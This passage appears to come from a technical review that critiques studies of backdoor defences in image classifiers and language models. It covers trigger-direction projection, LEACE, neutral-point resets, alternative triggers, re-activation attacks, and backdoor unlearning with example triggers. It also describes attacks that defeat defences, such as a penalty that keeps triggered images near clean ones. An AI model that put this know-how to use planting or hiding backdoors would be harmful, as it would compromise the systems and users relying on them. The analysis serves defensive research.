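Across the 12 networks, the correlation between the new margin and the flip rate was −0.98. Yu uses this to explain when projection works, but the correlation nearly follows from the definitions, because an image's label flips exactly when its own new margin is negative. He also suggests that defenders calculate the margin on one batch of matched pairs before deciding whether to use projection. A defender with such a batch could just as easily apply the projection and count the flipped labels.

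The size of the margins is more informative. A lead of 0.444 logits makes the target class only about 1.6 times as probable as the runner-up. A network that gives the target class 99% probability has a lead of at least 4.6 logits. Yu doesn't report the margins before the edit, but if his networks were confident then, projection removed most of the target class's lead and usually left just enough for it to win.

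A flipped label may still be wrong. Yu doesn't report recovered accuracy, so the 85.8% for BadNets includes any triggered frog images that the edited network classified as cats.

### LEACE and the pooled mean

Yu also tried LEACE, which makes a concept undetectable to any linear classifier. He gave it matched pairs and applied it to the same representations to erase the presence of the trigger. The average attack success rate fell only from 99.5% to 99.2%, and even BadNets still worked 97.7% of the time.

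Yu attributes this to the overlap with the target class. Another possible reason is that *LEACE* uses the mean of clean and triggered data together as its reference point. Triggered images then move only about halfway back, as in the earlier two-dimensional example, which may not be far enough to change the label.

The edit may also have made the network worse at classifying clean images in a way Yu's figures don't show. After exact erasure, clean and triggered images have the same mean representation. The final layer is linear, so each class's average logit must also be the same for both groups. If nearly all triggered images are still classified as the target class, the logits for clean images of frogs and trucks have probably shifted towards that class too. That would explain why accuracy on the target class rose from 96.9% to 99.6%. Yu treats the rise as a sign that LEACE preserves the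 network's performance, but he doesn't report accuracy on the other classes.

Erasing the trigger with LEACE at an earlier layer would give a weaker guarantee. The layers that follow form a nonlinear classifier, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a nonlinear classifier may still detect a concept when the group means are equal.

Another method in Yu's comparison is meant to avoid the overlap. He adapted it from DAMP, a technique for making a network forget a whole class. It takes the centroid of the triggered images, subtracts whatever a combination of the clean class centroids can account for, and reduces the final layer's response to the remainder. The average attack success rate stayed at 99.5% and target-class accuracy at 96.9%. Yu blames how the method chooses the strength of its edit. If triggered images look like the target class at this layer, the clean centroids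 already account for most of their position, so there may also have been little to remove.

Yu concludes that any linear eraser must remove either too little to change the prediction or so much that it damages the target class. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) reports a similar difficulty in image generators, where erasing one concept can degrade others that the edit is supposed to preserve, particularly those correlated with the erased concept or not orthogonal to it.

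### Moving flagged images to a neutral point

InstantForget, Yu's own defence, doesn't delete a direction. After its Mahalanobis gate flags an input, it replaces the representation h with

new h = (1 − β)h + βM

where M is the mean representation of clean images from every class except the target. In the main experiments β was 1, so the new representation was simply M.

On the same 12 networks, this reduced the average attack success rate to 7.1%. The rate was zero for Blended and SIG, 0.7% for BadNets and 27.7% for WaNet. The gate missed 27.8% of triggered WaNet images, so almost all the attacks that still worked were probably on images it had not flagged. Clean accuracy fell from 95.4% to 89.2%, and target-class accuracy to 84.7%, because no aeroplane the gate flags can keep its label.

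Yu then varied the point to which the defence moves flagged images. The table gives averages over the 12 networks, in percent.

| Edit | Attack success | Clean accuracy | Target-class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5 | 95.4 | 96.9 |
| Flagged images to zero | 99.8 | 89.0 | 98.4 |
| Flagged images to the target-class mean | 99.8 | 89.0 | 98.4 |
| Flagged images to the mean of all classes | 83.1 | 89.0 | 95.8 |
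| Flagged images to the mean of non-target classes | 7.1 | 89.2 | 84.7 |
| All images to the mean of non-target classes | 0.0 | 9.8 | 0.0 |

Moving images to the target-class mean failed, as expected, but moving them to zero failed just as badly. At zero, each class's logit equals its constant, b(c), so the target class must have had the highest constant in these networks. Moving images to the mean of all classes worked little better. Attack success there had a standard deviation of 38.8 points, which is consistent with ten of the networks giving that mean the target label and two giving it another label. Poisoning had roughly doubled the number of training images with the target label, which probably made the networks more likely to choose that label when they had little other evidence.

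The reset preserves little information. In the last row, where Yu moved every image to the non-target mean, the network's accuracy was about chance. Flagged images all receive the same label, which is correct for about one in nine of them if triggered images come equally from the nine other classes. Rejecting flagged images would block just as many attacks, so the low attack success rate is mainly evidence that the gate detects triggered images. The comparison with projection is also uneven, because Yu applied projection to every image, without the gate.

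Four established methods that repair the weights left average attack success rates between 33.0% and 57.4%, but they preserved more clean accuracy, between 92.5% and 94.2%. Retraining from scratch on clean data did better than all four, with 2.0% attack success and 95.3% clean accuracy. Yu had planned to test eight other methods, including FT-SAM and SAU, which did well in Iwahana and colleagues' experiments, but he left them out because their runs failed or produced incomplete logs.

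### How the defence's settings were chosen

InstantForget calculates its means and threshold from clean images alone. But Yu chose the number of images, the false-alarm rate and β by comparing 64 combinations on held-out images that included triggered ones. A defender who has never seen the attack couldn't make that comparison. The defender also has to know the target class to leave it out of M.

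The settings transferred fairly well. Yu tested them unchanged on networks with two other target classes, where attack success rates averaged 5.2% and 8.2%. Target-class accuracy was 93.7% for one but only 72.6% for the other, so the loss in accuracy depends on the class. The average attack success rate was below 11% on six of eight architectures, but it was 72.0% on EfficientNet-B0 and 89.1% on VGG16-BN, where the gate rarely flagged triggered images.

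Choosing settings separately for each type of attack would have reduced false alarms. A false-alarm rate of 2.6% was enough to stop every SIG attack, with clean accuracy at 93.6%. Yu kept the higher rate of about 10% because it was necessary against WaNet.

An attacker can also defeat the reset while the gate is working. Yu trained networks with an extra penalty that kept triggered images close to the centre of the clean ones while preserving the target label. The gate still flagged 96.9% of triggered images, but attack success after the reset was 99.6%. If β was still 1, the network must have assigned the target label to M itself, apparently because of the penalty.

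### Why an earlier layer might work

Yu's results seem to conflict with those of two other groups. Ahlers and colleagues restored nearly every label in many networks by subtracting an average displacement, and Karayalçin and colleagues removed most backdoors from vision transformers by editing the weights. One difference is that Yu edited only the last hidden layer.

Ahlers and colleagues provide the cleanest evidence that this matters, because they applied the same edit at different layers. For both Blended and WaNet, subtraction restored far fewer labels after the last block than at the best layer. An early layer may represent the trigger as a texture or distortion that has little to do with the target class, aeroplanes, but by the last layer the network has converted it into evidence for that class.

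Both studies also found BadNets the easiest attack to remove in the last layer, followed by WaNet and then Blended. Ahlers and colleagues did not test SIG.

This makes the choice of layer the best-supported explanation, but the evidence comes from subtraction. Ahlers and colleagues tried projection only as a variant of FIRE, and Yu did not repeat his audit at earlier layers, so whether projection would improve as much as subtraction does is untested.

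### Where the projection measures from

The layer can't be the whole explanation if the last-layer results also differ. In Ahlers and colleagues' 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, subtraction after the last block restored 50.6% of labels for Blended, so at most 49.4% of triggered images can have kept the target label. Yu's projection left 88.8% with that label. For WaNet, 68.3% kept it after projection and at most 40.0% after subtraction. BadNets doesn't follow this pattern, since 13.9% kept the target label after projection and at most 21.4% after subtraction.

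The reference point could account for some of this. In the earlier two-dimensional example, projection through the origin removed too much, but it can also remove too little. Suppose ordinary frogs have an average component of −2 along the trigger direction, because they lie farther from the aeroplanes in that direction than the origin does. If the trigger adds 7, triggered frogs have an average component of 5. Subtracting 7 returns the average to −2, while projection through the origin leaves it at 0, still closer to the aeroplanes than it was before the trigger was added.

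Yu's results make this plausible. His networks assigned the target label to the zero vector, and projection through the origin gives an image the same component along u₁ as the zero vector. The average margins remaining for WaNet, Blended and SIG were also small enough that lowering the target logit by one more unit would have made all three negative. Measuring from the non-target mean, which the networks did not assign to the target class, might have been enough.

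Comparing the two studies can't establish this, because they differ in other ways. Ahlers and colleagues used a modified ResNet-18 and subtracted the mean displacement, while Yu used a standard ResNet-18 and deleted the top singular vector. Yu's BadNets patch was also larger than the usual one in *BackdoorBench*. A direct test would apply both edits to the same networks along the same direction, but Yu did not include subtraction or projection about a clean mean in his audit.

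The origin can still work as a reference point. Weight orthogonalisation also projects through it, and Karayalçin and colleagues found that this reduced the average attack success rate in vision transformers to 6.7%.

### One edit or many

Karayalçin and colleagues removed their direction from all the weights that write to the residual stream, while Yu edited a single layer. In the same vision transformers, the weight edit restored more labels than subtracting the direction at one layer. This suggests that repeated removal helps, but the weight edit also projects the direction out instead of subtracting it, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of repetition.

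Editing several layers often helps by preventing later layers from restoring the trigger's effect. Restoration can't explain why Yu's projection failed, because only the classifier comes after his edit. Editing earlier layers too could still have helped by removing the trigger before the network turned it into evidence for the target class. In that case, more edits would help partly because they include better layers. *LEACE* describes concept scrubbing, which applies the method at each layer in turn, but Yu tested LEACE only at the last layer.

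The success in vision transformers also had a drawback that overall accuracy doesn't show. Karayalçin and colleagues list a recall figure for each model but don't define it. It is probably the share of clean target-class images that the model still recognised, because the values for CIFAR-100 are whole percentages and that dataset has 100 test images per class. The table gives the figures for CIFAR-100 with 5% of the training data poisoned.

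| Attack | Target-class images recognised before (%) | After weight orthogonalisation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91 | 70 |
| WaNet | 75 | 14 |
| BPP | 73 | 38 |
| SSBA | 89 | 74 |
| TrojanNN | 90 | 0 |
| Blended | 92 | 81 |

Overall clean accuracy changed by at most 1.5 points in these models. For TrojanNN, however, the edited model no longer recognised any images from the target class, so the fall in attack success to zero is not evidence that the edit removed only the backdoor. Target-class accuracy fell least for Blended, the only one of these attacks that still worked after the edit.

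On Tiny ImageNet, with a tenth of the data poisoned, the edit did little damage to the target class. For TrojanNN, it reduced attack success to 0.8%, and recognition of the target class fell from 92% to 88%. For SSBA, it reduced attack success to 0.1%, and recognition fell from 94% to 90%. The trigger and target-class directions must have been separate enough in those models for the edit to remove the first without losing much of the second. Karayalçin and colleagues don't investigate why TrojanNN behaved so differently on the two datasets.

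A fairly simple set of experiments on Yu's 12 networks could separate these explanations. He could repeat the projection at each layer, compare the origin with the non-target mean as a reference point, and apply the same type of edit to one layer or several. He would need to report recovered accuracy and target-class accuracy for each test, because a low attack success rate can also mean that the network no longer classifies aeroplanes correctly.

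## Does a backdoor have only one direction?

Removing a known trigger's direction removes the whole backdoor only if nothing else can activate it. Other inputs might reach the same part of latent space, and later training might move the direction or bring it back. But if several triggers in one model depend on the same mechanism, removing one trigger's direction could also weaken the others.

### Other inputs that reach the target class

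Abad and colleagues use the term "alternative trigger" for a change to an image that differs from the attacker's trigger but produces the same target label. They argue that every backdoor has alternatives, for three reasons:

1. The trigger moves most images' final hidden representations substantially along one average direction.
2. Moving a representation in that direction raises the target class's logit and changes the others little.
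3. The network compresses many pixel values into fewer features, so different pixel changes can cause the same movement.

Counting dimensions illustrates the third reason. A CIFAR-10 image contains 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, and a ResNet-18's final representation contains 512. The network is approximately linear for very small changes, so there are at least 2,560 linearly independent ways to change a triggered image slightly while keeping nearly the same representation.

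This counting argument doesn't depend on poisoned training, so it applies equally to a clean network and to the shift that separates frogs from aeroplanes. The argument makes alternatives to a trigger very plausible, but it doesn't show that the backdoor makes them possible. Abad and colleagues also define the "backdoor region" as every representation that the final layer assigns to the target class, which includes those of real aeroplane photographs.

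In their main experiment, they planted backdoors in ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, then repaired the networks with two fine-tuning methods. BAN disturbs a network's neurons during fine-tuning so that the network learns to resist the disturbance, and NAD trains the network to imitate the internal attention patterns of a clean one. They then tested the original trigger and small pixel changes optimised to produce the target label on the repaired networks. The table gives success rates in percent.

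| Attack | Original trigger, after BAN | Optimised changes, after BAN | Original trigger, after NAD | Optimised changes, after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.7 | 80.9 | 8.9 | 63.4 |
| WaNet | 8.6 | 82.0 | 10.4 | 68.1 |
| Blended | 9.4 | 87.5 | 7.9 | 79.1 |
| Input-Aware | 21.1 | 74.2 | 10.4 | 85.0 |

Abad and colleagues conclude that the repairs removed the trigger but not the backdoor. However, they computed a separate change for each image and each network, so these changes are not triggers in the usual sense, which an attacker can prepare in advance. They say the strongest evidence for their view would be a single change that works on many images and networks, but they leave the search for one to future work.

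### The missing clean networks

Small optimised changes to an image, called adversarial perturbations, also fool ordinary networks. If the pixels can be changed enough, these perturbations can make most undefended classifiers predict almost any class. A success rate of 80% on a repaired network therefore means little unless it is compared with the rate on a network that never had a backdoor.

Abad and colleagues did not measure that rate. They tested clean networks only with the original triggers, which worked at about chance level, and took this to confirm that the networks had "no inherent backdoor region". The result shows that clean networks had not learned the triggers, but not how well they resist optimised perturbations.

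Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, did make this comparison. They looked for one small perturbation, shared by all images, that would make a trigger work again in a repaired network, and tried the same kind of perturbation on clean networks. The table shows their success rates with full access to the network, averaged over attacks and defences.

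| Network and data | Clean networks (%) | Repaired networks (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.0 | 93.9 | 8.9 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 39.8 | 71.0 | 31.3 |
| ResNet-18, traffic signs | 53.3 | 67.1 | 13.8 |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 68.8 | 85.2 | 16.4 |
| Average | 61.7 | 79.3 | 17.6 |

Repaired networks were more vulnerable in all four cases, so part of the backdoor probably survives. But most of the attack success did not require a backdoor, especially in the ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, which Abad and colleagues also used for their repair tests. The success rate on clean networks of this type was 85.0%, near the top of the 63% to 87% range that Abad and colleagues found for repaired ones. The comparison is rough because the two studies limited the perturbations differently. Still, a separate perturbation for each image is easier to find than a shared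 one, so at the same size limit, separate perturbations should succeed on clean networks at least as often as shared ones.

The size of the perturbation may be more informative than whether one exists. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) notes that clean networks also have patches of the kind Neural Cleanse looks for, but these tend to be large relative to the image, while backdoor triggers are small. A better test of a repair would compare how large a perturbation must be to cause misclassification in clean, backdoored and repaired versions of the same network.

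### Whether alignment identifies the backdoor

Abad and colleagues anticipate part of this objection, noting that a perturbed cat image might be classified as a dog because it resembles one, not because of a backdoor. They therefore design their perturbations to favour movement along the trigger direction, which they believe ensures that the backdoor is responsible.

Their own comparison weakens that claim, because ordinary targeted perturbations, computed without knowledge of the trigger direction, did just as well. The comparison covered ResNet-18 networks for three datasets and four attacks. With the largest changes allowed, 32 of the 255 brightness levels per colour value, the ordinary perturbations had the higher success rate in 11 of the 12 cases and tied in the other. They also aligned with the trigger direction to a similar, though consistently smaller, degree.

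Abad and colleagues infer that both kinds of perturbation converge on a large backdoor region, but the alignment they measured has a simpler explanation. They measured it in the last hidden layer, where Yu found that the trigger direction almost coincides with the target-class weights. Any perturbation that produces the target label would tend to align with the trigger direction there, whether or not it used the backdoor. Comparing the perturbed images with real images of the target class would help distinguish the two explanations, as would measuring alignment at an earlier layer.

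### Adversarial perturbations in vision transformers

Karayalçin and colleagues did look at earlier layers. They changed each colour value in clean images by at most 8 on the 0–255 scale to make backdoored vision transformers assign the images to any wrong class. At each layer, they then measured the cosine between the resulting shift in the class token and the trigger direction.

The table gives mean cosines for images that ended up in the target class, in networks trained on CIFAR-100 with 5% of the data poisoned.

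| Attack | Images moved to target class (%) | Layer 5 | Layer 6 | Layer 9 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 5.5 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| WaNet | 1.9 | 0.05 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| BPP | 31.2 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

For WaNet and BPP, the perturbations seem to activate something close to the backdoor from the middle of the network onwards. Misclassification alone doesn't explain this, because images that moved to other classes aligned much less, with layer-6 cosines of −0.12 for WaNet and 0.32 for BPP.

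The BadNets images also reached the target class, but their shift had almost nothing in common with the trigger direction until the last layers. Karayalçin and colleagues attribute most of the late rise in similarity to the predicted label itself. This is direct evidence that a perturbation can produce the attacker's label without using the attacker's backdoor. They suggest that small perturbations can imitate a subtle trigger, such as a slight warp, but not a clearly visible patch.

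The pattern varies between networks. On CIFAR-10 with 5% poison, the mean cosine for WaNet at layer 6 was 0.13, with a standard deviation of 0.40. On Tiny ImageNet, SSBA was also among the attacks that perturbations could exploit, but the effect was much stronger in one network than another. With 10% poison, 70% of perturbed images moved to the target class, and the mean cosine at layer 6 was 0.81. With 5% poison, 4% moved, and the mean cosine was 0.30.

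Other evidence suggests that backdoors change how a network responds to perturbations. *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2022) finds that adversarial examples made for backdoored models have significantly different features from those made for clean models. But perturbations do not always favour the target class. In Abad and colleagues' WaNet network on CIFAR-10, untargeted perturbations produced the target label only 1% of the time, compared with 38% in one of Karayalçin and colleagues' transformers. The WaNet backdoor was fairly weak, with an attack success rate of 60%, which may be part of the reason.

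Karayalçin and colleagues also tried the reverse, perturbing triggered images until the model no longer assigned them the target label. For six of seven attacks on CIFAR-100 at a 5% poisoning rate, between a fifth and a third of the images returned to their original class. The published figures for TrojanNN conflict, with 46% in one place and 6% in another.

These perturbations moved images against the trigger direction for every attack, including BadNets. At layer 11, images that regained their original label had a mean cosine with that direction of −0.68 to −0.91, depending on the attack. Images that ended up in another class usually moved against it almost as much, so reversing the trigger's effect did not guarantee the right label. Under TrojanNN, however, those images had a mean cosine of only −0.18.

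The two BadNets results plausibly differ because a perturbation can supply any evidence for the target class on a clean image, but on a triggered image it has to overcome the evidence the trigger has already supplied. Part of the reversal must also come from leaving the target class, since the trigger and target-class directions overlap in late layers. For BadNets, the cosine was zero at layer 5 and −0.64 by layer 9. For SSBA, it was already −0.79 at layer 6, which is harder to explain by the final label alone.

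### What a repair leaves behind

Zhu and colleagues tried to measure the remaining backdoor without attacking the network again. They find the neurons in the backdoored network that respond most to the trigger, then compare those neurons' activity on triggered images across three networks: the backdoored one, the repaired one and a clean one. If S is the similarity between two networks at one layer, with 1 meaning identical, their backdoor existence coefficient is

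average over layers of [S(repaired, backdoored) − S(clean, backdoored)] / [1 − S(clean, backdoored)]

A network identical to the backdoored one scores 1, and a network that is only as similar to it as the clean network is scores 0. For example, if the clean network's similarity to the backdoored one at some layer is 0.4 and the repaired network's is 0.85, the repaired network scores 0.45/0.6, or 0.75, at that layer.

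The coefficient stayed high after several repairs that had reduced attack success almost to zero. It was lower for SAU, FT-SAM and i-BAU, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to these methods' similarity to training on adversarial examples. In most cases, networks with higher coefficients were also easier to attack again.

However, the comparison with a clean network is not entirely fair, because only the repaired network starts with the backdoored network's weights. It would therefore probably resemble the backdoored network more than the clean one does, even in neurons unrelated to the trigger. Calculating the same coefficient for those neurons would show how much of the score is specific to the backdoor.

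The FST defence left an especially high coefficient, even though it cut the original triggers' success rate to 2.4%. FST resets the network's final layers before fine-tuning, so the trigger can still shift the representation much as before, but the new classifier no longer associates that shift with the target class. This may be enough if the network is never changed again.

Many networks change because users fine-tune them for new tasks. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) argues that backdoor features can remain even when attack success is low after a repair, and that researchers should also measure how well the repaired model resists attempts to reactivate them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' one-layer edit would have failed such a test, since the backdoor returned within ten training steps.

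Abad and colleagues also tried unlearning, which means fine-tuning the network on triggered images with their correct labels. Unlearning the original trigger reduced its success rate to about chance for every attack except Input-Aware, but alternative triggers often remained highly effective.

Abad and colleagues then unlearned the alternative triggers instead. In ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, the perturbations used in this training still worked 97.7% of the time for BadNets, 99.3% for WaNet and 95.7% for Blended. Before any unlearning, ordinary targeted perturbations of the same size had worked 98.2%, 99.1% and 97.0% of the time, so the training seems to have had almost no effect. They attribute this to a broad backdoor region that remains when any one trigger is removed. But ordinary adversarial perturbations are also hard to remove by training, so a clean network might have given a similar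 result.

They treat Input-Aware as a partial exception because its alternative triggers worked only 17.8% of the time after unlearning. Ordinary perturbations of that size had worked on only 22.3% of images in the first place, so there may have been little for the unlearning to remove.

### Eight backdoors in one language model

The image experiments on alternative triggers planted one backdoor per network, so they can't show whether different backdoors share a mechanism. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, tested this by putting eight in the same language model. Each trigger was a sequence of three rare words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu". The backdoors came in four pairs:

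- continue the text in French or German
- describe something positive or negative
- write "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE"
- write only in capitals or only in lower case

The researchers used a small and a larger model from each of three families: Llama, Qwen and the French-English Gaperon. To remove a backdoor, they trained the model for 20 steps on ordinary text with the trigger inserted and the normal continuation unchanged. They also trained a control model on ordinary text without triggers.

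Removing one backdoor often suppressed others. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either letter-case backdoor also suppressed the French one. Most of these effects were mutual. The control training did not affect the backdoors, so forgetting during training does not explain the suppression. Scores on general benchmarks stayed within about a point of the control's.

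The effect also occurred between backdoors planted at different stages of training. Gaperon's developers planted its French and German backdoors during pretraining, and Bouger and colleagues added the other six afterwards. In the larger Gaperon model, removing either language backdoor also removed the other and weakened the lower-case backdoor. Removing the lower-case backdoor weakened both language backdoors.

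The two fixed-sentence backdoors were the main exception. In the larger Llama model, they still worked almost every time after Bouger and colleagues removed any of the other six, but removing a fixed-sentence backdoor weakened some of the others. Bouger and colleagues suggest that producing one exact sentence may depend on a broader or more robust mechanism than changing the style or language of the text.

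### Comparing what two removals change

To explain which removals carry over, Bouger and colleagues introduced the Cross Activation Shift Distance, or CASD. Suppose the question is whether removing the German backdoor also removes the French one. The calculation has four steps:

1. Run the original backdoored model on English texts that end with the French trigger, and record the activity of every attention head and MLP at the last token.
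2. Do the same after removing the French backdoor. For each component, calculate the average cosine distance (one minus the cosine) between its old and new activity. This gives a list of numbers, p(French).
3. Repeat step 2 with the model from which the German backdoor was removed, still using the French trigger, to get p(German).
4. Add up the absolute differences between the two lists:

CASD = sum over components of |p(German) − p(French)|

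If a model had only three components and p(French) were (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), a removal with the list (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) would have a CASD of 0.2. One with the list (0.1, 0.1, 0.0) would have a CASD of 0.8, so it would be less likely to suppress the French backdoor.

CASD tracked the remaining attack success closely. Their rank correlation, which is 1 when two quantities always rise together, was between 0.875 and 0.945 in the four Llama and Qwen models and about 0.7 in the two Gaperon models. The relationship looked more like a threshold than a straight line, because an untargeted backdoor usually kept working until CASD fell below some level and then failed abruptly.

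Some of this correlation is built in. At the start of every removal, the model has not changed, so CASD and attack success are both high. When a removal suppresses the French backdoor, the model's activity after the French trigger has to change, which will often lower CASD. CASD therefore describes successful transfer without establishing its cause.

Two triggers can also have a low CASD without sharing a direction, because the lists record how far each component's activity moved but not which way. If one removal changes a component's activity from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and another changes it from (1, 0) to (0, −1), both changes have a cosine distance of 1, so they are identical under CASD.

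All eight triggers had the same form, so the models might partly have learned to ignore any three strange words in a row. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge this and ran a small test in which the trigger for positive text was ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji one, but removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. They attribute the limited transfer to their choice of pair and expect a letter-case backdoor would have shown more transfer, but they did not test one.

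They propose that developers plant their own backdoors and then remove them, in the hope of also removing any that an attacker has planted. They warn that attackers could respond by designing backdoors that require unusual changes to remove.

### When new backdoors overwrite old ones

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Collapse*, tested a defence of this kind. In one example, the attacker's trigger was "Current year: 2024". Without knowing this, the defenders trained the model to answer two triggers of their own, "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi", with "What can I say".

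Prompts with the attacker's trigger then appeared close to prompts with the new triggers on a two-dimensional map of the final layer's activity, but not in the middle layers. Lin and colleagues explain that the new training overwrites the old backdoor's answer, so all three triggers lead to similar responses. If so, the prompts are close together in the final layer because their outputs are similar. Triggered images can likewise converge in the last layers of a classifier after starting in different places.

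The overwriting was incomplete, so Lin and colleagues added a penalty that pulls the final representations of the two known triggers together. They then trained the model to respond normally to prompts containing those triggers. Across three models and three kinds of trigger, this reduced the unknown backdoor's average success rate from about 97% to 4.4%. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean examples left it at about 74%.

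The location of a backdoor can also change. Lin and colleagues disabled attention heads in a Qwen model one at a time to see which ones the attacker's trigger relied on. After they added the new backdoors, the most important layer for the attacker's trigger shifted from layer 18 to layer 4, the same layer as for the new triggers. Disabling a single head in the most important layer reduced the attacker's success by about 40% on average before they added the new backdoors and by about 94% afterwards. A trigger direction estimated before such training could therefore be out of date, although the experiment did not measure the direction itself.
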